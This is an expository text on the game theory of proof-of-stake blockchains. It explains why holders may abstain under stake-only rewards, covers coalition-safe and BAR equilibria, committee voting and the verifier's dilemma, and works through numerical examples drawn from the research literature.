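Eva, Farid and Grace each own a third of the coins in a small proof-of-stake system. Each can run the software at a cost of 10 or stay offline. The protocol splits a reward of 300 equally if at least one of them runs it, and pays nothing otherwise. The table follows one path from all-honest play with ε = 0.

| State | Eva | Farid | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three run | 90 | 90 | 90 |
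| Eva leaves | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Farid leaves too | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Grace leaves too | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eva gains 10 by leaving, and then Farid does too. Grace stays, because leaving would cut her payoff from 90 to 0. She has become pivotal, meaning that the protocol now works only if she stays. Eva and Farid have no reason to return, so the path ends with one holder running the system.

Any of the three holders could have left first, so the cone contains all seven profiles in which at least one holder runs, and excludes only the one in which everybody is off. The protocol fails the test for abstaining at the first step, and would pass only if ε were at least 10. The holders' total payoff rises from 270 to 290 as two of them leave, because their payoffs don't include security. The ledger keeps running with one holder left, but an attacker then has to take over only one machine, and a single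 power cut can stop the ledger.

The path assumes that holders move one at a time and see what the others have done. If all three decide at once and each expects the other two to run, all three stay off and get nothing. There is also an equilibrium in which each holder runs with probability 68%. A holder who runs gets 90. One who stays off gets 100 if at least one of the others runs, which has a 90% chance, so both choices are worth 90 on average. In this equilibrium, nobody runs about 3% of the time.

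*Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) reaches a similar result for people who must pay to contribute a share of a secret. A stable group is just large enough to reveal the secret, because any extra member could drop out and save the cost. If nobody can reveal the secret alone, it is also stable for nobody to contribute. The same is true of the three holders if the protocol needs two of them. Eva leaves, and the path stops because Farid and Grace are both needed. But everyone staying off is now also an equilibrium, since one holder who starts running pays 10 and gets nothing. The cone starts from all-honest play, so it does not contain this second equilibrium. A system that stalls could get stuck there even though the analysis found no path to it.

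### Groups that act together

Some operators control many validators, and separate owners can also coordinate. Kiayias and Stouka (2020), in *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs*, test whether a group can gain by deviating together. They compare two independent runs of a protocol. In one, a coalition of at most *t* parties follows the rules, and in the other it does whatever it likes. Everyone outside the coalition is honest in both. The protocol is a coalition-safe equilibrium if, with overwhelming probability,

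*U*max(deviating) ≤ *U*min(honest) + ε · |*U*min(honest)| + ε′.

*U* is the coalition's joint utility. New coins are useful to their owner only if other people recognise them, so Kiayias and Stouka compute the utility as each outsider sees it. Outsiders can see different chains and disagree about how much the coalition has earned, so the formula compares the maximum utility for deviating with the minimum for honesty. It has a proportional tolerance, ε, and a fixed one, ε′.

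If Eva and Farid act together, they earn 180 by running and 200 by staying off while Grace runs, a gain of 20. Either of them alone would gain 10 by staying off. Under a fixed tolerance of 15, honest behaviour counts as stable against each of them alone but not against the pair. Under a proportional tolerance of 12%, it counts as stable in both cases, because the gain is 11% each time. An analyst who chooses a fixed tolerance therefore has to decide how large a group it covers.

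"With overwhelming probability" makes the test stricter than one based on averages. Suppose a deviation gains 50 coins one time in ten and loses 10 otherwise. It loses 4 on average, so a party that maximises its expected utility would stay honest. But a one in ten chance of gaining is not negligible, so the protocol fails the coalition-safe test. The condition also needs long runs. Clara gets 100 slots on average in a run of 1,000, but the number can easily vary by 10 either way. Even if she is honest in two such runs, her income in the first exceeds her income in the second by more than 5% about a third of the time. Over a million slots this practically never happens.

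Kiayias and Stouka add that a coalition that does no work has zero utility, so in any coalition-safe equilibrium honest parties can't be much worse off than zero. Economists call this kind of requirement a participation constraint. Stouka (2021), in *Incentives in Blockchain Protocols*, describes it as the condition that taking part brings no less utility than staying out. Their remark applies to systems that pay only for blocks. Under stake-only rewards, absent parties collect the reward without the cost of taking part, so honest parties have to do nearly as well as absent ones.

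For Bitcoin with fixed mining difficulty, Kiayias and Stouka prove that honest mining is a coalition-safe equilibrium even against all miners but one, if the miners care about rewards or profit. For rewards, the tolerance in the proof is

ε = 4δ(1 + *s*) + *s*,

where *s* is the expected number of blocks per round and δ allows for random variation. With *s* = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, ε is about 6%. For profit, the tolerance grows as costs take a larger share of the reward, because the same gain is a larger fraction of a smaller profit. If costs take 80%, it is about 35%. The proof only gives an upper limit on what deviating could earn, so the actual gain may be much smaller, but the theorem alone would not rule out a gain of a third.

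The result fails when miners care about their share of all rewards or when difficulty adjusts, because a coalition can then gain by keeping blocks secret. The proofs assume that the coalition fixes its mining costs at the start, so they don't cover miners who switch machines on and off as conditions change.

*STAKE* (2026) argues that no consensus protocol can resist coalitions of every size, since a large enough group can always prevent agreement. Miners who care only about block rewards would lose their income if the ledger stopped, but a group that has bet on the coin's price could profit. Rational protocol design also treats the deviating parties as a single attacker, and it tests protocols for attack-payoff security and incentive compatibility.

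### Parties who don't maximise profit

A third approach, the BAR model, sorts participants into Byzantine, altruistic and rational parties. Byzantine parties may do anything, including harm themselves to hurt others. Altruistic parties follow the protocol regardless of their payoff, and rational parties maximise theirs. If a protocol makes honesty the best choice for rational parties, an analyst can count them as honest and apply the ordinary security theorems. A weaker result shows only that the ledger stays secure even if rational parties deviate.

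*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina, 2024) defines an equilibrium for this setting. Each rational party chooses the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff, given that the Byzantine parties may do anything and the altruistic and other rational parties keep to their strategies. Such an equilibrium always exists in a game with finitely many strategies if parties can randomise.

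The table applies this rule to Grace, where *f* is the number of Byzantine parties among the other two holders. To test whether honest behaviour is stable, the analyst assumes that the other rational and altruistic holders run. A Byzantine holder hurts Grace most by staying off.

| The other two holders | *f* | Grace runs | Grace stays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both altruistic or rational | 0 | 90 | 100 |
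| One Byzantine, one altruistic or rational | 1 | 90 | 100 |
| Both Byzantine | 2 | 90 | 0 |

Honest behaviour passes the test only if both of the other participants are Byzantine, because only then must Grace assume that the ledger depends on her. If even one of them is reliably altruistic, she abstains, so a protocol can pass with two Byzantine participants and fail with one or none.

A protocol designer doesn't know how many parties of each type will join. Reynouard and colleagues therefore call an equilibrium globally stable up to given numbers of Byzantine and rational parties if it also holds for all smaller numbers, and locally stable if it holds for numbers close to an estimate. Local stability suits a network whose membership is fairly well known, but a claim that a public system tolerates "up to a third" Byzantine parties needs global stability. In their study of the verifier's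 dilemma, the temptation to vote for blocks without checking them, they found that honest behaviour in standard voting protocols is never stable in either sense.

They compare this with a stricter notion, the BAR-strong equilibrium, which also covers coalitions. It requires that Byzantine behaviour never lowers the other parties' payoff, and that no group of rational parties up to a given size can make all its members better off, whatever the Byzantine parties do. Such an equilibrium rarely exists. If both of the other holders are Byzantine, Grace does best to stay off when they run and to run when they stay off, so neither choice is always best. Coalitions are another obstacle. For example, the shopkeepers Ana and Ben would both gain by leaving their only Nash equilibrium together.

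Where such an equilibrium exists, it gives a stronger guarantee than the coalition-safe test in that it allows for Byzantine parties outside the coalition. It is weaker in that it does not rule out deviations that leave a coalition member worse off. If one member gains 30 and another loses 10, their joint utility rises by 20, so the protocol fails a coalition-safe test with a tolerance below 20 but can still pass the BAR-strong test. Joint utility is the better measure when one operator owns all the validators in a group, or when members can pay each other.

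The results of a mixed model also depend on how many altruists the analyst assumes. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) gives a briber a share α of the stake and divides the rest into a rational fraction β and an altruistic fraction 1 − β. If the briber owns 10% of the stake and can afford to pay every rational validator, it controls a third of the stake once β reaches 26%, and more than half once β passes 44%. Avarikioti and colleagues assume that no validator is altruistic, and keep users safe by relying on one honest computer outside the validator set that stores and relays the record. β is hard to estimate from a working network, because a rational validator behaves exactly like an altruistic one as long as honesty pays.

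## When rewards follow stake whether or not the holder takes part

Some proof-of-stake systems pay every coin holder in proportion to their coins, whether or not the holder runs the software. Karakostas and colleagues prove that such a system fails the compliance test for abstaining unless the tolerance ε is large enough to cover the cost of taking part. The proof compares a party's profit from following the protocol with its profit from abstaining.

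### The gain from staying away

Take one party and suppose that everyone else is honest. The comparison needs four quantities:

- *W* is the party's pay, ξ(μ) · *T*, which it collects if at least one block appears during the run.
- *K* is the expected cost of honest work over the whole run.
- α is the probability that no block appears when everyone is honest.
- β is the probability that no block appears when this party stays silent throughout and everyone else is honest.

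An honest party collects *W* with probability 1 − α and pays *K*, so its expected profit is

(1 − α) · *W* − *K*.

A silent party makes no queries and pays nothing. The ledger still lists its coins, so it collects *W* with probability 1 − β, and its expected profit is

(1 − β) · *W*.

Subtracting the first profit from the second gives

gain from abstaining = *K* − (β − α) · *W*.

A party that abstains saves the whole cost of its work and loses its reward only when its absence leaves the chain with no block. If the net gain from abstaining exceeds ε for some party, honest behaviour is not an ε-Nash equilibrium.

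For Clara, who owns 10% of the coins, *W* is 1,000 coins and *K* is 200. If she stays silent, the chain remains empty only if she was due to lead all 1,000 slots, so β is 0.1 to the power of 1,000. When everyone is honest, each slot has a leader who signs, so α is zero. The formula therefore gives the same 200 coins as the earlier comparison of her profits, minus a negligible amount.

### What the proof assumes

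Failing the compliance test takes more than a profitable deviation, because compliance follows only best responses. Karakostas and colleagues therefore also show that silence beats every strategy that never misses a turn. Suppose a party can make up to *q* queries in a slot. A party that never misses a turn makes at least one query where an honest party makes at most *q*, so it pays at least *K*/*q*. It can't collect more than *W*. Its profit is at most *W* − *K*/*q*, and silence is better whenever

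*K*/*q* > β · *W*.

Whatever the party's best response is, it must then involve missing some turns.

The published lemma uses a stricter condition than the argument needs, λ > β · *W* · *q*, where λ is the price of a single query. Clara makes one query per turn at 2 coins, so this condition requires β to be below 0.2%. The inequality above holds for any β below 20%, and at 20% her gain from leaving disappears.

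The lemma assumes a synchronous network, but Clara's case hardly depends on that assumption. If the network dropped 5% of blocks, the probability that no block arrives from the other parties in a given slot would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. The chance of 1,000 such slots in a row is still practically zero.

The formula for the gain doesn't depend on how costs arise either. *K* can be a sum of query costs or a flat monthly fee, as long as the party saves all of it by switching off. Somebody who rents a server for other purposes and also runs the node on it saves much less.

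The lemma applies only to the first departure, when everyone else is still working. β rises as others leave, so the same party's absence may matter later.

### Which parties can leave safely

β depends on how much power the party has and on how many absences the protocol can withstand. Suppose the protocol keeps its liveness as long as the parties who deviate hold less than 1/*x* of the power. With *n* parties, the average share is 1/*n*. If *n* is greater than *x*, at least one party must hold less than 1/*x*, and the protocol keeps running without it. For that party β is negligible, and its gain from leaving is practically its whole cost *K*.

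Karakostas and colleagues draw this corollary from the lemma, and its condition is easy to meet. A protocol that tolerates deviations by less than a third of the stake needs only four parties to meet it, and one that tolerates less than half needs three.

The corollary gives the gain as the largest cost of any party, but its proof concerns a small party, whose cost may be lower. Suppose three holders own 60%, 20% and 20% of the coins, and each signature costs 2 coins in a run of 1,000 slots, so their costs are 1,200, 400 and 400. If every block needs votes from two-thirds of the stake, the chain stops when the largest holder leaves, so that holder would not save 1,200 by leaving. If one small holder leaves, 80% of the stake still votes, so that holder can save 400, which is the right bound for this system. The published corollary avoids this problem only because it applies the lemma's condition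 to every party, which rules out anyone whose absence would probably stop the chain.

For single-leader protocols, a separate theorem puts numbers into the lemma. Let λ be the price of a signature, *N* the number of slots, and μ the share of the largest party, which must be below one half so that it can't influence the choice of leaders. The protocol is then non-compliant for every ε below

μ · *N* · λ − μ^(*N*+1) · *T*.

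The first term is the party's cost, since it expects to lead μ · *N* slots. The second is its reward, μ · *T*, multiplied by μ^*N*, the chance that it leads every slot. If Clara is the largest holder, the bound is 200 coins. A largest holder with 40% of the stake would save 800.

### In dollars

Suppose a system distributes $100 million a year in proportion to stake. Karakostas and colleagues give a 2022 price of $180 a month for a Cardano node, and at that price taking part costs $2,160 a year. A holder with 0.1% of the stake is due $100,000 a year whether or not it runs a node.

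By the formula, a holder should stay only if (β − α) · *W* is greater than *K*, that is, if its absence raises the chance of failure by more than *K*/*W*.

| Share of stake | Yearly pay | Rise in the chance of failure that justifies staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10,000 | over 21.6 percentage points |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | over 2.16 points |
| 1% | $1,000,000 | over 0.216 points |
| 20% | $20,000,000 | over 0.0108 points |

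A holder due less than $2,160 a year in rewards should leave even if its absence would certainly stop the system. If taking part cost $480 a year, as it does for the home Ethereum validator, every threshold in the table would fall to less than a quarter of its value.

In a single-leader protocol, the chance that a 20% holder leads every slot is 0.2 to the power of the number of slots. Over six slots that is 0.0064%, already below the holder's threshold of about one in 9,300 (0.011%). Over a year it is practically zero, so under the model's payment rule even a holder this large gains $2,160 by leaving.

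A fall in the coin's price could make up for this. In an extension of the model, Karakostas and colleagues multiply a party's rewards by an exchange rate that may depend on how the party behaves. A party that would earn no outside income by abstaining then has a reason to stay if its absence would reduce the value of its rewards by more than the cost of the node. For the 0.1% holder, that one absence would have to lower the price by more than 2.16%, which is hard to imagine.

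The extension counts only newly earned coins. If the $100 million is a 5% return, the total stake is worth $2 billion. The 0.1% holder owns $2 million in coins besides its yearly rewards, so a price drop of about 0.1% would cost it more than running a node. For the 20% holder, with $420 million in coins and rewards, a drop of about 0.0005% would be enough. Large holders therefore have another reason to run nodes, which the lemma omits, but it applies only if the market notices their absence and the price falls.

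### One block pays everybody

The payment rule in the model requires only one block in the entire run. Suppose a system pays once a year and every holder but one has left. The remaining holder can run a node for a day, at a cost of about $6, sign a block and switch the node off for the rest of the year. The protocol then pays out the full $100 million, even though the ledger recorded only one batch of transactions all year.

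A holder of any size can do even better by waiting than by staying completely silent. Reading the chain is free in the model, so if Clara knows which slots she leads, she can wait until her last one and sign only if the chain is still empty. She is then sure of her pay as long as she leads at least one slot, and she almost never spends the 2 coins. In a single-leader protocol, the term (β − α) · *W* therefore does little to deter holders from abstaining, because a holder can remove the risk of an empty chain with a single signature.

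The rule treats any chain that isn't empty as one that works. Karakostas and colleagues connect the two through liveness, since a protocol that keeps recording new transactions must produce a block when somebody submits one. But a block can also appear in a system that has stopped serving its users. They write that if a party with two-thirds of the stake abstained from Ouroboros, the single-leader protocol on which Cardano was built, probably no block would appear. Yet the other holders would still lead a third of the slots. Over 1,000 slots, the chance that none of them ever leads is (2/3)^1000, or about 1 in 10^176. The system would lose its security guarantee, but it would keep producing blocks and everyone would collect full pay.

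### Paying by the round

Suppose instead that the protocol divides the pot over the slots and pays out each part, still in proportion to stake, only if its slot has a block. In Clara's system, each slot now carries 10 coins. When she leads, the holders get those coins only if she signs. Signing costs her 2 coins and brings her 1, so she stays silent, and the other holders lose 9 coins between them. Only a leader with more than 20% of the stake would sign, because its share of the 10 coins must exceed the 2 it spends. If the protocol paid all 10 coins to the leader, any leader would sign.

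Suppose running costs don't depend on stake. A holder with share μ leads a fraction μ of the slots and collects a fraction μ of each slot's pot, so it loses μ² · *T* a year by abstaining. The table shows this for the $100 million system, where each holder saves $2,160 by abstaining.

| Share of stake | Loss from leaving if one block a year is enough | Loss from leaving if each slot needs a block |
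|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | practically 0 | $100 |
| 1% | practically 0 | $10,000 |
| 20% | practically 0 | $4,000,000 |

Payment by the slot removes the trick of signing one block and stopping. It also gives holders with more than about 0.46% of the stake a reason to keep working, but smaller holders still gain by leaving, so the lemma's conclusion holds for them.

Even large holders gain by taking part only if rounds are very short. When the protocol pays rewards after every five slots, as long as at least one of them has a block, a round is empty with probability 0.2^5, or 0.032%, if a holder with 20% of the stake leaves. That holder loses $6,400 a year by leaving, which is more than it saves. With six slots per round, it loses only $1,280 a year and does better to leave.

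Many systems require votes rather than a single leader's block. Chaidos, Kiayias and Markakis (2023) model such systems in *Blockchain Participation Games*. In each round, the protocol makes each participating user eligible with probability *p*, and the round succeeds if at least *k* eligible users do their task. Keeping a list of who did the task adds a lot of overhead when the protocol compresses many signatures into one short proof, so they consider a rule that pays a reward *r* to every eligible user who runs the software, as long as the round succeeds. Running the software costs *a* per round, and doing the task costs a further *b*.

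A user who cares only about money does the task if

(chance of success with the user's contribution) − (chance of success without it) ≥ *b*/*r*.

The left side is the probability that the user is pivotal, meaning that exactly *k* − 1 other users contribute. Once there are more than enough contributors, this probability falls as more people contribute. In one example there are 60 users, *p* is 0.3, *k* is 13 and the task costs a tenth of the reward. Chaidos and colleagues show that if the cost is at most about 14% of the reward, there is an equilibrium in which some users do their tasks and the rest collect the reward without doing them. At a cost of a tenth, 48 users do their tasks and 12 don't. Each of the 48 has a 10.5% chance of being pivotal, just enough to justify the cost. A forty-ninth contributor would have a 9.8% chance, which is too low.

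They find this encouraging because 80% of the users contribute. But with 48 contributors, only about 72% of rounds succeed, compared with 94% if all 60 users did their tasks. For full participation to be an equilibrium, the reward would have to be about 32 times the cost of the task instead of 10 times.

The example is also kinder than a system that pays absent holders, because the 12 free riders still have to run the software. If they could switch it off and collect the same reward, a user would take part only if the expected benefit covered both costs:

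*p* · (chance of being pivotal) · *r* ≥ *a* + *p* · *b*.

If *a* and *b* are each a tenth of the reward, the chance of being pivotal has to be at least 43%. With these values of *p* and *k* it never exceeds about 14%, so nobody does the work.

Research on Algorand, a proof-of-stake system that for several years paid holders according to their stake, reached a similar result for rewards paid each round. Fooladgar, Manshaei and colleagues (2019), in *On Incentive Compatible Role-based Reward Distribution in Algorand*, modelled a single round as a game and found that it was not a Nash equilibrium for everyone to cooperate. *IRS* (2023), which proposes a different reward scheme for Algorand, also describes free riding as a weakness of the simple stake-based scheme.

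### Does everybody leave?

Karakostas and colleagues warn that abstention could delay blocks or even cause a "tragedy of the commons", in which all users abstain and the system halts. But each departure makes the remaining parties' participation matter more, and at some point one of them may become pivotal and stay, as Grace did in the three-holder example. Whether that happens early enough to protect the ledger depends on the protocol and on how the coins are distributed.

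In the first example, a protocol needs votes from two-thirds of all registered stake and pays rewards only for rounds that produce a block. A hundred holders each own 1% of the stake and are due $1 million a year. Thirty-three of them can stop voting and blocks will still be produced. If one more stopped, no blocks would be produced, and that holder would save $2,160 but lose $1 million, so the other 67 keep voting.

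With exactly 67 voters, a round fails if any one of them is offline. If each machine is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, all 67 are online only 51% of the time. Some absent holders would then gain by coming back. When 71 holders run their machines, each is pivotal in about 0.47% of the rounds in which it is online, which is worth about $4,700 a year to it. A 72nd holder would be pivotal in only 0.07%, worth about $660 a year, and so would stay away. At 71, fewer than one round in a thousand fails, so users notice almost nothing. But an attacker can stop the ledger by knocking out 5 holders, compared with 34 if all 100 took part.

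The outcome is much worse in a single-leader protocol that pays by the slot if many holders each own a small share of the coins. Suppose 1,000 holders own 0.1% each. Each loses $100 by leaving and saves $2,160, however many others are working, so each is always better off leaving. All 1,000 leave and the ledger stops. Each ends up with nothing, whereas full participation would have left each with $97,840. The warning is entirely right in this case. Widely spread ownership, which designers usually want for security, makes the problem worse.

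Participation can also fall past the pivotal point if many holders switch off at about the same time or can't tell who is still running. In simulations by Fooladgar and colleagues, even a small number of defecting nodes could leave Algorand unable to add new blocks. *Reward Mechanism for Blockchains Using Evolutionary Game Theory* (2021) warns that when validators collect rewards merely for being on the list, the votes may never reach a quorum, the minimum number needed for a decision.

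Restarting a stopped system is difficult because, as in the three-holder example, nobody gains by returning alone when a round needs more than one contributor. A group could gain by returning together, but when eligibility is random it may need many more than *k* users. Chaidos and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they say they are not very worried because a group of at least *k* could return and gain. In their example with 60 users and *k* = 13, a group of exactly 13 would succeed only if all of them were eligible, which happens about once in six million rounds. Even if the protocol pays everyone who does the work, the task itself is free and the software costs a tenth of the reward, at least 36 of the 60 would have to return together to come out ahead.

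### Why the argument doesn't carry over to mining

The derivation relies on the silent party still being owed *W*. A PoS ledger lists a party's coins whether or not the party takes part, but a protocol can detect a miner's power only while the machines run, so it can't pay for idle ones.

A PoW system can still pay in proportion to power. Karakostas and colleagues mention FruitChains, a design whose rewards roughly follow each miner's share of the computing power. But the protocol measures that share by the guesses a miner actually makes. A silent miner appears to have no power and collects nothing, so the second line of the derivation becomes 0 instead of (1 − β) · *W*. The gain from abstaining is then

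*K* − (1 − α) · *W*,

which is positive only if mining was unprofitable to begin with.

Suppose a miner has 10% of all machines, the pot is 10,000 coins and running the miner's machines costs 200 coins. At full power, the miner earns 1,000 coins and makes a profit of 800. If it switches off half its machines while everyone else carries on, its visible share falls to 5 out of 95. It then earns about 526 coins, pays 100 and makes a profit of about 426. A PoS holder with the same share and costs who does half the work under stake-only rewards still earns the full 1,000 coins and saves 100.

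The difference comes from what the protocol can observe. If a PoW system measured each miner's power once and then based a year's rewards on that figure, miners would have the same reason to switch off afterward. A PoS system can remove the reason to abstain by paying only for work that appears on the ledger.

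## When a committee has enough votes without yours

Many proof-of-stake systems make a block final once a quorum of voters has signed it. A final block benefits everyone who uses the ledger, including people who didn't vote. If enough others are sure to vote, an additional voter uses resources without affecting whether the block becomes final.

### A hundred voters

Suppose 100 people have one vote each and a block needs 67 votes. Voting costs each of them *c*, for running a machine and sending the vote, and the protocol pays nothing for it. A final block is worth *v* to each of the 100, whether or not they voted. Stake-only rewards can count as part of *v*, because they go to everyone when a round succeeds. Let *c* be 1 coin and *v* be 20 coins. Whether one of them, Hana, should vote depends on how many of the other 99 do.

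| Others who vote | Hana votes | Hana stays away |
|---|---|---|
| 67 to 99 | 19 | 20 |
| 66 | 19 | 0 |
| 0 to 65 | −1 | 0 |

If more than 67 people vote, any of them can save a coin by staying away, so no turnout above 67 is an equilibrium. With exactly 67 voters, any of them who left would save 1 coin but lose 20, and any of the other 33 who joined would pay a coin for nothing. A turnout of 67 is therefore an equilibrium whenever *v* is greater than *c*. Nobody voting is also an equilibrium, since one vote can't make a quorum.

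In the equilibrium where 67 of the 100 members vote, no vote is wasted, but the members need to know which 67 should vote. There are about 3 × 10^26 ways to choose them, and every member would rather be among the 33 who get the block without voting.

Without a list, all 100 might follow the same rule and vote with some probability *x*. Hana is then pivotal with probability

C(99, 66) · *x*^66 · (1 − *x*)^33,

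where C(99, 66) is the number of ways to pick 66 people out of 99. She will leave the decision to chance only if voting and staying away are worth the same to her, so this probability has to equal *c*/*v*. It is highest when *x* is two-thirds, at about 8.5%. Random turnout of this kind is therefore possible only if *c* is below about 8.5% of *v*. If voting cost 2 coins instead of 1, the only equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike would be for nobody to vote. With 1,000 voters and a quorum of 667, the limit drops to about 2.7%.

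When voting costs 1 coin, two values of *x* work. If everyone votes with probability 71.4%, the block becomes final 86% of the time and each person expects 16.5 coins, compared with 19 if everyone voted. If everyone votes with probability 61.7%, the block becomes final only 16% of the time and each person expects 2.6 coins.

The lower value is a tipping point. If *x* slips to 60%, Hana's chance of being pivotal falls to 3.3%, too low to justify spending a coin. She and the others then vote less often, and turnout falls until nobody votes. If *x* rises to 75%, the chance falls to 1.5%, so people also vote less often, but this brings turnout back towards 71.4%. Zhang and Tian (2022), in *On Blockchain We Cooperate*, studied committee members who copy whatever paid off in earlier rounds. They also found several stable outcomes, with full, partial or no cooperation, and the starting conditions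 determine which one a committee reaches.

Paying for votes can make full turnout an equilibrium. If the protocol pays 2 coins for each recorded vote on a block that becomes final, Hana gets 21 coins by voting and 20 by staying away when everyone else votes. But the reward doesn't change the bottom row of the table, so nobody voting is still an equilibrium. Ethereum and Tendermint, a widely used voting protocol, both pay for recorded votes.

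### Drawing the committee by lot

Large systems often pick voters at random for each round, and people have to run the software before they know whether they will be picked. Chaidos and colleagues call the decision whether to run it a participation game. In the basic version, the protocol pays the reward *r* only to those who do the task, whereas the version in the previous section pays people either way. The task costs nothing beyond running the software. As before, running the software costs *a* per round, the draw picks each participant with probability *p*, and a round needs at least *k* contributors. A successful round is also worth *v* to everybody, including those who abstain.

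Suppose first that *v* is zero, so users care only about their pay. Taking part is worthwhile if

*p* · (chance that the draw picks at least *k* − 1 other participants) · *r* ≥ *a*.

That chance rises as more people take part, so each person who joins makes joining more attractive to the rest. Among the 100 unpaid voters, an extra vote beyond the quorum made joining less attractive. Chaidos and colleagues prove that if users don't randomise, there are at most two equilibria, one in which everyone takes part and one in which nobody does. In their example with 60 users, *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 13, full participation is an equilibrium if the reward is at least about 3.5 times the running cost. In that equilibrium, no group of users can all gain by leaving together.

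When *v* is positive, some users may abstain and rely on the others' work. If *v* is no larger than *r*, a stable mix of abstainers and contributors needs at least (2 − *p*)(*k* − 1)/*p* contributors. In the 60-user example, that minimum is 68, so no stable mix is possible.

Users with a better chance of being picked have more reason to take part. In another example from the paper, the draw picks each of two large holders with probability 1/2 and each of two small holders with probability 1/4. The round needs two contributors, the software costs 1 and the reward is 5. If only the large holders take part, a small holder who joined would earn the reward with probability 3/16. The expected reward is about 0.94, less than the cost, so the small holder stays out. If the other small holder has already joined, the probability rises to 13/64 and the expected reward to about 1.02, so joining is worthwhile.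 Either both small holders join the large ones or neither does, and both outcomes are equilibria. Nobody taking part is also an equilibrium.

### Preparing before the draw

An operator may have to reserve computing power or bandwidth before the draw, and that costs money even if the draw then picks somebody else. Zhang (2026), in *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment*, adds this cost to the model. Users choose among three options:

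- Abstain, which costs nothing.
- Register only, which costs *a*.
- Register and prepare, which costs *a* + *h*, where *h* is the price of holding capacity ready. A prepared user always does the task if picked.

When a round succeeds, everyone gets *v*, every registered user gets a registration reward *r*₁, and each picked user who did the task gets a contribution reward *r*₂ as well. When it fails, nobody gets anything. Compared with only registering, preparing gains a user

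*p* · [*r*₂ · *A* + (*r*₁ + *v*) · *E*] − *h*.

Here *A* is the chance that the draw picks at least *k* − 1 of the other prepared users, and *E* is the chance that it picks exactly *k* − 1. The user earns *r*₂ only by doing the task, but receives *r*₁ and *v* either way unless the user is pivotal, so *r*₁ and *v* affect the decision only with probability *E*. In a large group *E* is close to zero and *A* is close to one, so the registration reward gives users almost no reason to prepare, and preparing is worthwhile only if *p* · *r*₂ covers *h*.

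The model distinguishes people who abstain and benefit from the value others create from people who register for the reward without preparing. If nobody registers without preparing and a round needs at least two contributors, abstainers and prepared users can coexist only when *p* · *v* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *r*₁. With *p* = 0.3, *v* has to be more than 2.3 times the registration reward, since a larger reward would lead abstainers to take part.

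People who only register need *r*₁ times the chance of success to cover the cost of registering, and they need enough others to be prepared that one more would add little. All three groups can coexist only if the cost of registering exactly equals that expected reward. If it were slightly lower, the abstainers would register, and if it were slightly higher, those who only registered would leave.

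Registration rewards can be very wasteful in the model's example with 60 users. Suppose the protocol pays 100 coins for registering and nothing for contributing, and that registering costs 50 and preparing costs 3. In one equilibrium, 48 users prepare and 12 only register, the same split as in the previous section. Now suppose registering and preparing cost 1 coin each, and the designer wants all 60 users to prepare. If the protocol rewards only registration, the reward has to be about 107 coins, and the average payout is about 6,000 coins a round. If it rewards only contribution, 6.9 coins is enough, and the average payout is 120.

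Zhang proves that 120 is the minimum here, because it equals the users' total costs. Some combinations of payments reach the same minimum, such as about 1.07 coins for registering and 3.4 for contributing. Paying only for contributions also ensures that registering without preparing is never profitable, so no equilibrium includes people who do that.

When users' chances of being picked differ, a registration reward can save money. In an example with two users, the draw picks one with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3, and the round needs only one contributor. Registering costs 2 and preparing costs 3. If the protocol pays only for contributions, it must offer 15 to cover the costs of the user less likely to be picked, and it overpays the other. A registration reward of 3 and a contribution reward of 8 also get both users to prepare, but reduce the average payout from 15 to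 about 12.67. Registration rewards can also have odd effects. In another of Zhang's examples, a user with a 50% chance of being picked only registers and relies on a user with a 40% chance to prepare.

At the minimum payout, the 60 prepared users only break even on average if *v* is zero, so a small rise in the price of electricity would make leaving the better choice. A designer would therefore want to pay more than the minimum. If a round needs at least two contributors, it is still an equilibrium for nobody to take part, because rewards arrive only after a success. Zhang suggests coordinating people's entry or paying for preparation in advance. The model also assumes that prepared users can't change their minds and that doing the task costs nothing extra. In practice, the contribution reward would also have to cover the cost of doing the task.

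### Voting without checking the block

Committee members are supposed to check a block before voting for it, for example to make sure that nobody in it spends coins they don't own. Members who give in to the verifier's dilemma and vote for every block without checking are in effect abstaining, but counting votes doesn't reveal this because the ledger doesn't record whether they checked.

Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues (2020), in *Rational vs Byzantine Players in Consensus-based Blockchains*, modelled a committee whose members take turns proposing a block. The other members decide whether to check it and whether to vote for it, and each step has a cost. If the block gets enough votes, everyone who voted for it receives a reward. If an accepted block is invalid, every profit-seeking member suffers a loss, whether or not they voted for it, because the ledger loses credibility. If a block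 gets too few votes, the next member proposes one. The model assumes that the loss is larger than the reward, the reward larger than the cost of checking, and the cost of checking larger than the cost of voting. Some members are Byzantine. They propose invalid blocks and vote only for invalid ones.

Suppose a committee has 100 members, 10 of them Byzantine, and a quorum of 67. The reward is 10 coins, checking costs 2, voting costs 1 and the loss from an invalid block is 1,000. The model then allows three quite different equilibria, one of which exists only under further conditions.

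| What the profit-seeking members do | Valid blocks | Invalid blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks or votes | fail | fail |
| Everybody votes, nobody checks | pass | pass |
| Members 1 to 44 check, members 45 to 100 vote unchecked | pass | fail |

In the first row, a member who voted alone would pay a coin and get nothing, since a single vote can't pass a block. No block ever enters the ledger, although 90 of the 100 members would profit from one.

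In the second row, about one block in ten comes from a Byzantine proposer and is invalid. Each profit-seeking member expects to lose about 91 coins a block (10 − 1 − 100). Refusing to vote would be worse, a loss of 100 coins, because the block passes anyway and the member gives up the reward. Checking the block would cost 2 more coins and wouldn't stop it from passing.

The third row works because the votes are allocated in advance. An invalid block gets at most 10 Byzantine votes and 56 unchecked ones, one short of the 67 it needs to pass. If a member who is supposed to check the block votes blindly instead, the total can reach 67. Members therefore check because each of them might be pivotal. A valid block passes by round 11 at the latest, since all 10 Byzantine members have had their turn by then.

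This equilibrium exists if the reward covers the costs and the loss from an invalid block is large enough. With these costs and a committee of 100, the loss would have to be about 66,000 coins to make a 2-coin check worthwhile, because a skipped check rarely matters. If the loss were 1,000 coins, the members would stop checking. A member who skips the check does damage only if the proposer is Byzantine and none of the other nine Byzantine members is among the 56 who vote unchecked. If one is, the invalid block gets at most 65 votes, and a single unchecked vote can't get it accepted. The chance that a skipped check matters is about 1 in 35,000.

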